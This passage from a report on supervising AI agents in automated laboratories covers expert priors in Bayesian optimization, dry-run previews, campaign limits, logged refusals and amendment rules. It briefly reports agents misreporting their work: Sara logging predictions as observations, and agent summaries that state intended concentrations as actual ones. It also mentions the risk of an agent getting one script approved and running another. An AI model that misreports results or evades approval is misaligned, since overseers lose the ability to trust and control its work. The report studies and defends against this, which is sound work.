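where π(x) is now the compiled belief and α is the trust placed in it, from 0.1 to 0.9. HapBO calculates α by multiplying the document's stated confidence by a value for the source of its beliefs, which is 1 for something the user stated and 0.65 for a language model's knowledge of the field. A medium-confidence document (0.5) written entirely from such knowledge gets an α of 0.325, so even the least favoured settings keep 67.5% of their score. At the maximum of 0.9 they keep 10%. These values are the researchers' own choices, which they describe as a simple rule that others could replace. Unlike Hvarfner and colleagues' prior, this one doesn't fade.

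The translation can lose much of what the expert meant. When Giroux and colleagues gave the translating model exact formulas to transcribe, the compiled beliefs had an average correlation of only 0.38 with the most accurate set of formulas, although they usually had a peak in the right place. Stronger models transcribed the formulas more faithfully but barely improved the search. The expert should still look at a plot of the compiled belief before the run, because a document can pass the validator and still misstate what she meant.

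### Human, model and combined priors

Giroux and colleagues compared three sources of knowledge using recordings from the brains of six rats. The electrodes in an array over the motor cortex differ in how strongly they make a given leg muscle respond, and the optimizer had 12 tries to find the best one. The test covered 40 combinations of rat and muscle. It replayed these recordings, so it is closer to laboratory work than software tuning is, but it involved no new experiments.

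One prior came from the language model alone. Another combined the model's knowledge with one sentence from an expert, who said that the top row and the two outer columns of electrodes usually worked best. The third, labelled human-only, summarized recordings from 17 other animals. With either prior that contained human knowledge, the optimizer needed fewer than six tries to match what it achieved in 12 without a prior. The model-only prior did not improve its performance.

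The comparison was not quite even, because HapBO's rule weighted the expert's beliefs more heavily. More weight would probably not have helped the model-only prior, because when the researchers asked the same language model for its single best guess, it chose electrodes that were worse than average. The result for the single sentence is the most useful, since a laboratory is more likely to have an experienced colleague than 17 earlier sets of recordings.

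The prior mainly reduced the number of experiments needed. In the paper's main comparison on these data, HapBO finished with an electrode that gave 78.5% of the best possible response, compared with 76.6% without a prior. A laboratory that can run many more experiments than it needs will gain less from a prior.

### Advice that changes during the run

HapBO uses a belief that is fixed before the first experiment, so a person can read all of it before approving the campaign. Other systems ask a language model for new advice as results arrive. This lets them correct a bad start, but nobody has approved the later advice.

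Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization*, describe LGBO, which consults a language model in every round. The language model must give a point or a region and a confidence between 0 and 1, in a fixed format. Software then raises the surrogate model's average prediction there by the confidence times the standard deviation, so a confidence of 0.5 adds half a standard deviation. The standard deviation is smaller where the laboratory has already measured, so the advice changes the prediction less there.

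Yuan and colleagues tested LGBO in a real laboratory, on electrolytes for a battery that stores energy in iron and chromium solutions. The system varied the ingredients' concentrations to improve a combined score for viscosity and conductivity. By the sixth round, LGBO had passed 90% of the best value observed, while ordinary Bayesian optimization and LLAMBO, another method that uses a language model, needed more than ten rounds. Some of LGBO's lead over ordinary optimization may come from its starting points, which the language model chose. LLAMBO had the same starting points, so they can't explain LGBO's lead over it.

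In *LLINBO*, Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025) offer three ways to limit a language model's influence. The simplest makes its suggestions less likely to be used over time. The second rejects a suggestion if the optimizer scores it too far below the highest-scoring candidate, and allows a smaller gap as data accumulate. The third provisionally assumes that the suggested settings would beat the best result the surrogate model predicts, then drops the suggestion if no outcome sampled from the surrogate model does so.

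Chang and colleagues tried the simplest version on a desktop 3D printer, adjusting five settings to prevent stray strands of plastic. The language model chose the settings for the first print, then had a 50% chance of choosing them for the second and a 10% chance for the tenth. Combining the model with Bayesian optimization nearly eliminated the strands and worked better than Bayesian optimization alone, while two methods that used only the language model showed no steady improvement. Each print took hours, and the researchers present the test as a demonstration.

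*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer that calls a language model only when progress stalls and the surrogate model is still uncertain. With ten variables, a stall initially means seven steps in a row that each fail to improve the best result by 5%. If the uncertainty is high, the language model proposes its own experiments. If it is moderate, the language model picks two of five experiments that the optimizer has shortlisted. The wait before the next call gets shorter after good suggestions and longer after poor ones.

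In a test on recorded data about catalyst mixtures that produce hydrogen, BORA had 47% lower cumulative regret (the total shortfall of its experiments from the best possible result) than ColaBO, a method that keeps one expert belief throughout. BORA did better than ColaBO on five of six tasks, but the difference across the six was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). A language model wrote the "human" beliefs that ColaBO used, so the comparison is weak evidence about real experts. However, on the hydrogen task BORA also beat one method that used what chemists had known beforehand. Cissé and colleagues attribute BORA's performance to its ability to revise its hypotheses, and they caution against concluding that language models are smarter than experts.

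### When the expert is wrong

The main objection to expert priors is that experts pass on their bias. Cissé and colleagues note that steering a search with human knowledge invites confirmation bias, and that even specialists lose track of a fast-moving literature. For example, if a chemist running a small campaign expects the best yield near 80 °C, most of the experiments will be near 80 °C, and so will the best result. She may then conclude that she was right, although the laboratory hardly tested other temperatures.

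Using a language model doesn't remove this problem, and the model's instructions can make it worse. LGBO's prompt tells the model to treat background knowledge as primary and past results as secondary, and to follow the background knowledge when they conflict. That may help when there are only three noisy measurements, but it is a poor rule for discovering that the background knowledge is wrong.

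Giroux and colleagues measured the damage from false beliefs on 40 tasks in which the optimizer tunes a machine-learning model in 16 trials. For each task, a program replaced the honest belief with one that peaked at the worst available settings. The false belief wasted some of HapBO's early trials, but HapBO then recovered better than every rival except BORA. With honest beliefs, every trust level from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the final regret (here, the gap between the best result found and the best possible) by about 55%. At 0.9, for example, it fell from 0.133 to 0.063 on a normalized scale. With false beliefs, the final regret rose as trust increased.

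On these tasks, high trust was barely better than low trust when the expert was right, and it did more harm when she was wrong. A trust of 0.1, which lowers no score by more than 10%, gave most of the benefit. Giroux and colleagues note that higher trust may work better on other problems, and results from software tuning may not carry over to chemistry. Still, a laboratory with no evidence about its expert's accuracy has good reason to start with low trust.

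A fading prior gives some protection against bias if the campaign lasts long enough for the prior to fade. Mathematical bounds can also limit the harm from bad advice. HapBO never picks an experiment with less than a tenth of the highest expected improvement available. If measurements have no noise, a completely mistaken belief can raise the theoretical ceiling on the final regret by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α), where α is the trust placed in the belief. That factor is about 1.5 when α is 0.325 and 10 when α is 0.9.

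Real measurements are noisy, and in that setting the theory favours reducing trust in the expert's belief as the campaign proceeds. For a different acquisition function, Giroux and colleagues construct a case in which a false belief held with constant trust keeps adding losses at the same rate, however long the campaign runs. If trust instead shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total extra loss grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of experiments. Chang and colleagues prove comparable long-run limits for their three methods. Yuan and colleagues' proof covers only a preference that stays fixed, whereas LGBO's advice can change every round. All of these results limit losses over a long campaign, so they offer little assurance to a chemist with enough material for only 12 experiments.

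A control run without the prior shows more clearly whether the prior helped. Giroux and colleagues ran HapBO and an ordinary optimizer with the same starting point, surrogate model and candidates, so that only the prior differed. Even honest priors helped unevenly. More than two thirds of the average gain on the tuning tasks came from one of five families of models, and in another family the prior made the result slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues added a different control, replacing the language model's regions with random ones of the same size and confidence. On a set of chromatography data, the random regions slowed the search, which is evidence that the content of the advice mattered.

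Researchers can repeat such controls on stored data at little expense, but in a laboratory a full control run doubles the cost. The software can instead record, in every round, which experiment it would have chosen without the prior. This uses no material. If the two choices are usually the same, the prior is having little effect. If they differ, the laboratory can run the choice made without the prior in perhaps one experiment in five, which also tests regions that the expert would have ignored.

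### Beliefs and safety limits

The same features that keep a prior from blocking discoveries make it unsuitable for preventing accidents. Suppose the chemist knows that a vessel may burst above 150 °C and enters this as a belief, giving hotter settings a thousandth of the weight of cooler ones. With Hvarfner and colleagues' formula and a β of 10, the penalty is still a factor of a thousand at the tenth experiment. By the fiftieth it has shrunk to a factor of four, and a promising prediction could outweigh it. HapBO's "avoid" term would not fade, but it would leave the dangerous settings with at least 10% of their score.

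HapBO therefore keeps beliefs separate from hard limits, and no belief can remove a candidate from the search. Hard limits are part of the search space definition, either as a range for each variable or as a separate filter for forbidden combinations, and they are in place before the software compiles any belief. Asking the expert whether any experimental result should change her mind helps distinguish a belief from a limit. "The yield drops above 90 °C" is a belief, because a good yield at 100 °C would refute it. "Never heat this vessel above 150 °C" is a limit, because a good yield at 160 °C would be no reason to relax it.

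The opposite mistake, entering a hunch as a limit, is more tempting because it looks cautious. If an expert enters her hunch about 90 °C this way, the campaign can't produce the results that would prove her wrong. Some software also learns limits from earlier runs. In a solar-plant simulation, for example, HapBO estimated the chance that each design would break a constraint. This is reasonable when a violation wastes only one simulation, but the software can't learn from violations unless they occur, so a person needs to set a pressure limit.

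That person should enter the limit directly. In HapBO, the document the language model writes also restates the range of every variable, and an error there could widen a limit while leaving the document valid. Software can compare each restated range with the one the person entered and refuse to start if they differ.

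## Showing the approver what a run would do

Even after a chemist has entered her limits and beliefs, some runs will still need her approval. Before she decides, the software shows her a what-if preview, which is a forecast of the proposed run in three parts. A dry run on a digital copy of the equipment shows whether the robot can carry out the steps. A cost estimate shows what the run would use up. A prediction from the surrogate model shows what the result might be, and so whether it could change what the laboratory does next. She needs all three because a run can be feasible and use few resources, yet have no possible result that would change her plans.

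### Dry runs on a digital copy

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, software that Google built to sit between an agent and a liquid-handling robot. VERID maintains a digital twin, a model of the equipment that it updates as work proceeds. The twin records the position of every arm and plate, the contents and liquid height of every well, and the number of unused pipette tips. Before a batch of commands can reach the robot, VERID runs the commands on a copy of the twin's current state, fast-forwarding through incubations.

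The dry run fails if a command would pipette into a plate with its lid on, draw from an empty well, overfill a full one or use more tips than the robot has. It also fails if the commands would combine reagents that the rules list as hazardous together. Most of these checks depend on the state of the equipment as well as on the code. A script that was fine on Monday may draw air on Tuesday if a trough has run low. VERID therefore repeats the check against the live state when the agent sends the commands to the robot.

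In one test, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a reagent trough at once. This would have caused a collision on the real robot, because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The simulator rejected the move, and the agent immediately changed its plan to mix with seven tips and take samples in two passes of four.

In supervised runs, the software tied the operator's approval to the exact script that had passed the dry run, so the agent could not get approval for one version and run another. Tobias and Wahab asked for this protection against later changes. Google still describes the system as a research prototype, according to a Chinese news report (张 2026, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*), and its scientists continue to check protocols and supervise the robot.

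Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs to turn a chemist's description of an experiment into a robot protocol. It relies more on language models to check its work. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of self-check. In a guided check, a language model goes through a list of common faults one at a time, such as inconsistent units, missing delays and the wrong plate. In an unguided check, a model reviews the whole procedure up to five times, looking for any mistake.

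The researchers scored 20 versions of AutoLabs on five experiments, running each version ten times and comparing its procedures with an expert's. The version that was best at chemical amounts had a typical error of about 3% of the range between the smallest and largest correct amounts. The best score for choosing the right steps was about 0.87, where 1 means the procedure included every step in the expert's and added none. Guided checks improved the choice of steps. Unguided checks cut the errors in amounts by more than half in most versions but also added unnecessary steps, such as splitting one addition of water into several.

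These versions used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since surpassed, so the error rates are probably out of date. The pattern of omissions may last longer. About half of the required temperature settings were missing when the description did not mention cooling the plate after heating, often including the cooling step itself, but hardly any were missing when it did. A preview that lists the settings the agent had to guess would show the approver where faults are most likely.

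### Showing the whole plan first

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and other light to more than 40 experimental stations. Losing the beam typically stops work for at least half an hour and affects dozens of experiments. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Accelerator Assistant, an agent there that takes requests in ordinary language. Before calling any tool, the agent writes a complete plan that shows which steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

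In the paper's main example, a user wanted to know how the height of the beam responded to undulators, which are rows of magnets with an adjustable gap. The user asked the agent to find the largest and smallest gap each device had used in the last three days, then move the device from one to the other and back while measuring the beam. The plan had six stages: working out the dates, finding the right control channels, fetching the records, calculating the limits, moving the magnets and plotting the results. Preparing this took a few minutes, compared with several hours for an expert writing the scripts by hand.

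A plan written before the first tool call can't include numbers the agent hasn't looked up yet. An operator who approved this plan would be agreeing to move each magnet between its recorded limits without seeing those limits. The facility also requires an operator's approval before the agent changes anything in the control system. By then the software has calculated the limits, so the operator can check them. A laboratory could likewise have a person approve the plan's logic first, then approve the risky physical step once its settings are known.

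The Accelerator Assistant runs on Osprey, a general framework (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). Osprey can pause before any step that has an effect and show the operator the pending plan or code. The operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps, and the software saves its state so that it can resume whenever the operator answers. Editing lets the operator correct one wrong waiting time without discarding the whole plan. An approver who can only say yes or no may let the error pass to avoid starting again.

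The undulator experiment is a demonstration on a real and expensive machine. It does not measure how often operators notice a bad plan.

### What the run would use up

A good dry run also produces much of the estimate of the time and materials a run will need. VERID's simulator has to count tips, reagents and elapsed time to check that the run is possible, so it can also report the totals. The approver can often work out the rest from the plan with simple arithmetic. The undulator request specified 30 points in each direction, with a five-second wait at each point and five measurements taken over about a second. That is 60 points at about six seconds each, or at least six minutes per device. The full set of measurements took about an hour.

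The approver also needs to know how much material will be left after the run. Using 2 millilitres of a sample is routine if the laboratory has 300 millilitres, but it needs careful thought if only 3 remain. The estimate should include language-model fees as well as materials. Having models check their work adds to those fees, and Panapitiya and colleagues found that self-correction significantly increased the amount of text their models processed.

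A single figure for a run usually covers only the case in which everything works. If the agent may retry a failed run twice without asking, the approver is authorizing up to three runs and should see the total for three. A failure can also have different kinds of consequences from a success. The undulator measurement needed an hour of machine time, but a mistake that lost the beam would have ruined other scientists' experiments.

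### What the result could change

Surrogate models already produce the forecasts an approver needs, but usually only the optimizer receives them. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, an agent called Sara can query the surrogate model as often as it likes before committing to a costly evaluation. It can request any candidate's predicted result, the uncertainty, and the probability that the candidate meets the constraints. It can also test how well the model predicts measurements that the software temporarily hides from it. None of these queries uses up an experiment. Sara's instructions then require it to state its current belief and what it should learn from the next evaluation, which leaves a record that a person can check.

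When the researchers hid the predictions, diagnostics and suggested experiments from the same agent, it made less reliable progress. The difference was clearest on random test functions with 12 and 16 variables, which the language model could not have recognized from its training. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of previews, because the agent lost the suggestions as well. All the tests also used computer benchmarks, including simulated reactions, and the agent read the predictions rather than a person. But the same figures could appear on a person's approval screen with almost no extra work.

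A forecast is most useful to an approver when it shows whether the result could change a decision. Suppose the chemist must scale up one of two recipes. Recipe A yields 70%. Recipe B's yield is either 60% or 76%, with equal probability, so its expected yield is 68%. If she has to choose now, she should choose A.

A perfect test of B would let her do better. Half the time it would show 76% and she would switch to B. The other half it would show 60% and she would stay with A. Her expected yield is then ½ × 76 + ½ × 70 = 73%, so the test is worth 3 points. In general:

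decision value = expected result if she chooses after the test − expected result if she chooses now

Now suppose B could give anything from 40% to 69%. Its yield is more uncertain than before, but she would stay with A whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision. A large uncertainty is not enough to justify a run.

In the first case, the decision value equals B's expected improvement over A, which is half of a 6-point gain, because the test is perfect and A's yield is already known. Real tests can be wrong. If the test identifies B's true yield correctly 80% of the time, a favourable result raises B's average to 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 60 = 72.8%. The chemist would still switch after a favourable result, but her expected yield, averaged over both possible results, is only 71.4%, so the test is worth 1.4 points. If the test is right 62.5% of the time or less, it is worth nothing,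 because even a favourable result doesn't raise B's average above A's 70%.

The chemist can compare these values with the price of the run. If each point of yield is worth $200 to the laboratory, the perfect test is worth $600 and the 80% test $280. A run that costs $400 would be worth approving only if the test were right more than 87.5% of the time.

The calculation covers one decision, but a run can have other uses. Testing B might improve the surrogate model's predictions for similar recipes, or reveal that a sensor has drifted. If the decision value is zero, the approver has reason to ask what else the run is for, and to reject the run if nobody has an answer.

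### What the approval screen should contain

The table shows a possible screen for an invented test of recipe B. The last column shows which entries came from the agent, because an approver should know this.

| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action and settings | Run recipe B at 95 °C for 40 minutes; the last approved run was at 80 °C | A program that reads the script |
| Guessed settings | Stirring speed, which the request did not specify | Comparison of the script with the request |
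| Exact version | Script 12; any edit cancels the approval | Control software |
| Dry run | Passed checks on volume, reach and stock; does not model mixing or carryover | Simulator |
| Materials, time and money | 2 ml of catalyst solution, leaving 1 ml; 50 minutes; $60, or $180 with two retries | Simulator and price list |
| Forecast | 68% yield, with a 90% range of 58 to 78%; 17 of the last 20 results fell within their ranges | Surrogate model |
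| Effect on the next decision | Above 70%, scale up B; otherwise keep A | Agent, edited by a person |
| Worst plausible outcome | A blocked tube and the loss of the sample | Someone who knows the equipment |
| Possible answers | Approve, edit, reject or ask a colleague | Control software |

The top of the screen should show what has changed since the last approved run, so that requests don't all look the same. The full script should be one click away, but few approvers will find a fault by scrolling through it.

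Software should also check the details that people tend to overlook. When a systems engineer with good knowledge of the robot worked with AutoLabs, both the steps and the amounts improved in most experiments. But the engineer did not notice that AutoLabs had left out stirring commands in one experiment and assigned caps and stirring speeds to the wrong plates in another. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that experts oversee the design while automated checks cover the procedural details. This was a single expert, so the result is only weak evidence of how often others would miss the same things.

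The same study gives some support for the option to ask a colleague. Three data scientists and software engineers answered AutoLabs's questions about the experiments. For the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting procedures were less accurate than those AutoLabs produced when told only to use its best judgement. An approver who has to answer a question she doesn't understand may make the run worse.

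These findings support parts of the screen, but none of the work described here tested whether a complete screen like this helps people reject bad runs. A laboratory that adopts one should therefore test it with a few deliberately faulty requests.

### How previews mislead

A dry run can only find faults that the simulator models. In VERID's first case study, the agent had to dilute four dyes repeatedly, halving the concentration at each step, but three of the concentrations fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. After ten steps at that rate, a dye would be about 40 times weaker instead of about 1,000 times. The agent suspected poor mixing. The operator watched video from the side of the plate and saw that the pipette tips were releasing liquid at the very bottom of the wells, where the dense dye stayed, and that some tips were pressed against the floor and partly blocked. Raising the tips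 by 1.5 mm and mixing from bottom to top brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

The seven-tip plan that avoided the collision with the trough caused another fault. Mixing coated the insides of the seven tips with dye, which later washed into the wells and added about 41% more than intended. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so its wells looked too weak and the tip appeared to be faulty. The agent found the cause by repeating the procedure with a different tip left dry, which moved the apparent fault to that tip. The simulator had correctly shown that the robot could carry out the revised plan, but it did not model the film of dye.

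Delley and colleagues used only dye and water, so these faults were inexpensive to find. A laboratory could do the same before it commits a scarce sample, then add each fault to the simulator's rules or to the list of things the simulator leaves out. That list is needed because a robot's software can accept a procedure that is chemically wrong. In AutoLabs, all the procedures from the engineer's sessions loaded into the robot's software, even though some lacked stirring commands.

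The digital copy can also start from a false record. If someone puts the wrong bottle in a rack, the copy will contain the intended liquid and the dry run will pass. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists sample mix-ups, contamination and gradual drift among the problems that make biological experiments deviate from their plans. Scanning a barcode or weighing a bottle before the run would catch some mix-ups that simulation can't.

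Forecasts also mislead when they omit uncertainty. The 3-point value of testing B comes entirely from the chance that B gives 76%, so the test looks pointless if the chemist sees only that A should give 70% and B 68%. Ranges help only if they are well calibrated, which the laboratory can check by comparing past forecasts with results. About 18 of every 20 results should fall within their 90% ranges. If only 12 do, the approver should treat the model's ranges as too narrow.

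In early tests of Sara, the agent occasionally recorded a prediction as if it were an observation, which would make this problem worse. The surrogate model would then be fitted to its own prediction, and its uncertainty would shrink without any new evidence. Explicit instructions against this worked in those tests, but a laboratory can prevent it more reliably by allowing only the instrument's software to write to the results table.

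A summary written by the agent under review may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. In one AutoLabs experiment, an ingredient had to be added from a 1% solution, and the weaker models treated the solution as pure. For a target of 0.4% in a 500-microlitre vial, that mistake means adding 2 microlitres instead of 200. The vial would contain only 0.004% of the ingredient, but the agent's summary would probably still list 0.4%, because that is what the agent meant to make. A short program that calculated the contents from the script and the stock list would show the true concentration.

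Asking the agent to check its own work again is only a partial remedy. In *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), AutoLabs's lead author says the self-check can repeat "until the system is confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors", but that confidence comes from the same kind of model that wrote the protocol. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols into Robotic Laboratory* (2026) describes a separate validation agent that looks for missing steps, inconsistent settings and steps in the wrong order, and returns any errors for correction. A second model may catch what the first one missed, but it can also misread an ambiguous request in the same way. The approver should see the calculation first, with the agent's explanation below it, when simple arithmetic can answer a question such as how much of an ingredient ends up in a vial.

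## Approving a whole campaign within fixed limits

If every run needs a preview and an approval, someone has to be available for every run. Alternatively, a person can approve the campaign's limits once (its objective, methods, samples, ranges and budget), and software can refuse anything outside them. Liu and colleagues did this on a real instrument in the oxidant screen mentioned earlier. They logged every refusal, and also when one of the limits changed without any approval step.

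### The approval card and the switch

The screen compared ways of turning p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into a dye. Six oxidant systems at four strengths, plus four controls, filled 28 wells of one plate. The agent proposed the design and chemists reviewed it. People then pipetted the reactions by hand, let them run for 16 hours and loaded the finished plate into a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. This instrument separates a tiny sample into its components and helps identify them. From then on, the agent chose which well to inject next and interpreted the results.

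Someone first has to register the plate, which records each well's contents and position. The software won't run a well without this record. The agent then drafts the limits from the researcher's request, and they appear in the project chat as a card with Approve and Deny buttons. The limits covered the objective, the measure for comparing wells, the instrument method, the injection volume, the permitted wells and a budget of 20 injections. Because the agent writes the objective in its own words, the researcher has to check that it matches her request. The software checks that the instrument can run the method before showing the card, so she doesn't have to.

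Keeping the method fixed protects the equipment and is necessary for comparing the measurements. If an agent changed the method halfway through, even to improve it, the results from before and after the change could not be ranked together.

A separate switch controls whether the agent may currently carry out the actions that the card allows in the campaign. A researcher can turn the switch off at any time, and this takes effect before the agent's next action that would alter anything. An emergency stop overrides both the card and the switch, but it was not tested in the physical campaign.

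The switch also allows the agent to submit single injections outside a campaign. The agent made 11 of these before the researcher approved the card, and there was one more injection, of plain solvent, during method setup. None of the 12 counted towards the budget, so the instrument ran 32 injections from the plate in all. That was harmless with draws of 0.2 microlitres, but it would matter with a scarce sample. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which two agents with separate allowances each buy an item although the task permits only one. Its remedy is a shared reservation. A laboratory could do the same by counting every use of a sample against one total, however it was requested.

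### From the agent's request to the instrument

The agent cannot send commands to the instrument. Each request passes through several checks, and any failed check returns a message with the reason.

1. Software around the agent checks the emergency stop, the execution switch and the campaign limits.
2. The records service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the user's project, then creates a record of the measurement.
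3. A service on the instrument's own computer reserves the instrument, checks the method against a list of approved ones and looks for space in the queue.
4. The software checks the instrument's status immediately after submission, in case the run failed to start.

Two computers check the method, so a fault in one check alone would not let an unapproved method through. Liu and colleagues describe no second check for the budget, which makes the number stored in the campaign record more important.

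### What happened in the campaign

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
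| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two submissions competing for it |
| Execution was switched off | 1 | An injection that nobody had enabled |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 runs waiting |

The agent was instructed to use a refusal to correct its request, and it generally did. When execution was off, it posted the request in the project room so that the researcher could review it and turn execution on. When another session had the instrument, the agent resubmitted the wells one at a time. When the queue was full, it postponed the request. The three repeated calls show why software should also detect when an agent repeats a call without changing it.

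At one point the researcher sent no message for 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. This was possible because an ordinary background program detected each finished measurement, copied the files and started a new turn for the agent. The agent then reread the saved records instead of relying on the earlier conversation.

By the end, the instrument had measured all 28 wells at least once, and 26 had given usable data. The campaign used 20 injections: 16 for wells not yet measured and four to repeat measurements of three wells. The agent flagged the two wells without usable data as probable sample-transfer failures.

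This is good evidence that an agent can do useful measurements overnight without a person approving each one, but weaker evidence that campaign limits restrain an agent. Eleven of the 12 refusals were about duplicates or a busy instrument, and none was for a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an overspent budget. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes, so the software had nothing to refuse for most of the unattended stretch. If requests were independent, an agent with a one-in-seven chance of breaking a limit on each request would still have about a 5% chance of making 20 requests without breaking one.

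The possible damage was small too. People had already made the plate, so a poor choice by the agent would waste a tiny amount of liquid and some instrument time. An agent that mixes or heats chemicals could do far more harm within its limits. The checks here would not help because they do not assess chemical hazards, so whoever approves the card has to assess them. The checks were also used on only one instrument, which doesn't show whether they would work on another with different queues, faults and dangers.

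Nobody ran the same screen with approval for each injection, so the campaign can't show how much of the researcher's time the limits saved or what a person would have caught. It also doesn't show how well the agent chooses wells on a limited budget, because the researcher soon asked for all of them. Liu and colleagues studied that separately by replaying the data under different budgets.

### A limit changed outside the approval step

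About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record. The software then enforced the limit of 30 as if it had been on the card.

The change did no harm because it came from the person in charge. But a check that reads only the current number can't distinguish an approved limit from a typing error or an edit by someone without authority over the campaign.

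The campaign then used exactly 20 injections, so the original budget would have been enough. Only 16 of the 28 wells were unmeasured when the campaign began, which left four injections for repeats. The extra ten injections could have helped only afterwards, when the researcher asked for the two failed wells to be run again. The agent resubmitted one, but the service refused it because someone was operating the instrument directly. The log shows no further injection of the other.

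The request also changed the campaign's purpose, which had been to find the well with the most product using a limited number of measurements. The agent could still choose the order and the repeats, but it could no longer skip wells it judged not worth measuring. An amendment form that showed only the budget would not have shown this change.

### What an amendment needs

Industries with hazardous plants or regulated studies already have rules for changing an approved plan. Before plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals make a change, the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, requires them to address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, the time period and the authorization. A US rule on protocols for laboratory safety studies, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.58.120 Protocol*, requires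 the study director to sign and date every change, with the reasons, and the laboratory to keep it with the protocol. Neither rule is about AI agents, but together they suggest most of what the oxidant screen lacked.

A change to the limits needs a new preview first, because the facts may have changed since the original approval. The preview should show the old and new limits side by side, what the campaign has used so far and what the change would add. In this case, it would have shown that the existing budget already covered every well.

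The amendment also needs a named approver with authority over whatever is changing. A chemist may have the authority to add ten injections but not to raise a pressure limit. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of data practices at a particle-physics experiment, recommends that every workflow open to an agent have an owner with scientific authority over it. Under that arrangement, the agent could propose a correction but not approve a calibration. Similarly, an agent can draft an amendment as long as it can't approve its own draft. Letting it do so is useful because it is often the first to detect that the budget is too small.

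A written reason helps the approver notice a change of purpose. The approver can't see the change from "we need ten more injections" alone, but adding "because we now want results for the whole plate" makes it obvious that the objective needs revising too.

The version record should keep the old limits and add the new ones after them. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for signed permissions for AI agents, likewise has people correct the history by adding entries, never by editing old ones. Each injection should carry the number of the version that permitted it, so anyone can later work out which rules applied.

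Finally, an approval should expire. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to a plan revision, the current state of the task and an expiry, and allows it to be used only once. If a company approves the payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier, the approval is no longer valid. A laboratory could cancel an approval when someone removes the plate or replaces a part that affects the measurements. If a network fault causes the software to process "add ten injections" twice, the single-use rule should keep the budget at 30 instead of 40.

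*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rules in use at a company that makes design software. Each approval there covers one exact version of the code. In one logged case, the code changed after approval, and the system did not accept the old approval or the old test results. Of five changes that reached this stage, three went on to a test release and two stopped. The record is small, comes from one company and has no comparison group, but it shows that approvals tied to one version can work in daily use.

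The table applies these requirements to the oxidant screen. The reason and expiry are invented, and the time estimate uses the 15 minutes per injection that Liu and colleagues assumed in their simulations.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Objective: from finding the best well to measuring every well. Budget: from 20 injections to 30 |
| Preview | 16 wells unmeasured at the start; 20 injections cover them with four to spare; ten more could take 2.5 hours |
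| Reason | The team wants to compare the weaker oxidants as well |
| Approver | The researcher responsible for the plate, with signature and date |
| Version | 2, which replaces version 1; earlier injections stay under version 1 |
| Expiry | After 48 hours, or when someone removes the plate |

Some adjustments should not require this form. OSHA exempts replacements in kind, such as swapping a worn part for an identical one. Similarly, the original card can include a small reserve for repeating failed measurements. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes that a new action needs no new approval if it falls within the scope of an earlier decision, but that any expansion of that scope should be a separate request.

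Tightening a limit should be easier than loosening it. According to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), clinical trial investigators need approval before departing from the protocol, unless they must do so to remove an immediate hazard to participants. A laboratory could let anyone on the team tighten the limits immediately but require approval to loosen them again. The tighter limits must still allow any step needed to make the equipment safe, such as cooling a hot vessel.

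A tighter limit also has to apply to work already in the queue. The queue in the oxidant screen could hold 20 runs, the whole original budget. If the software checks limits only when runs are submitted, all 20 might still run after a researcher cuts the budget to 10. A second check as each run leaves the queue would prevent this.

The laboratory also has to close the old route by letting only the approval software change the limits. If the new route is slow, people will look for a way around it or ask for an inflated budget at the start, so an amendment should take about as long as reading the card did.

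### Schema-gated workflows

The oxidant screen had one instrument and one repeated action, so its limits fitted on a card. Many computational campaigns chain different tools together, and the chain can make no sense even when each step is valid. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the complete chain before any of it runs. The check uses a schema, which is a machine-readable description of what a valid request must contain, such as its fields, types and permitted values. In this schema-gated workflow, the user and the language model can discuss anything, but the software runs only requests that match the schema.

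Strickland and colleagues give the example of a three-step search for new materials: load a dataset, train a surrogate model on some of its columns, and use that model to propose candidates. A check on each step alone might accept a request to train on a column that isn't in the dataset, because the column name is valid text. A check on the whole workflow compares the steps and catches the mismatch. The software then asks the user for the missing or corrected value.

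Such a system also makes changes easy to review. If a user asks to switch the method for testing a model, the software changes one field in the previous request and validates it again. An approver can see what changed, which would be much harder if the agent had written a new script.

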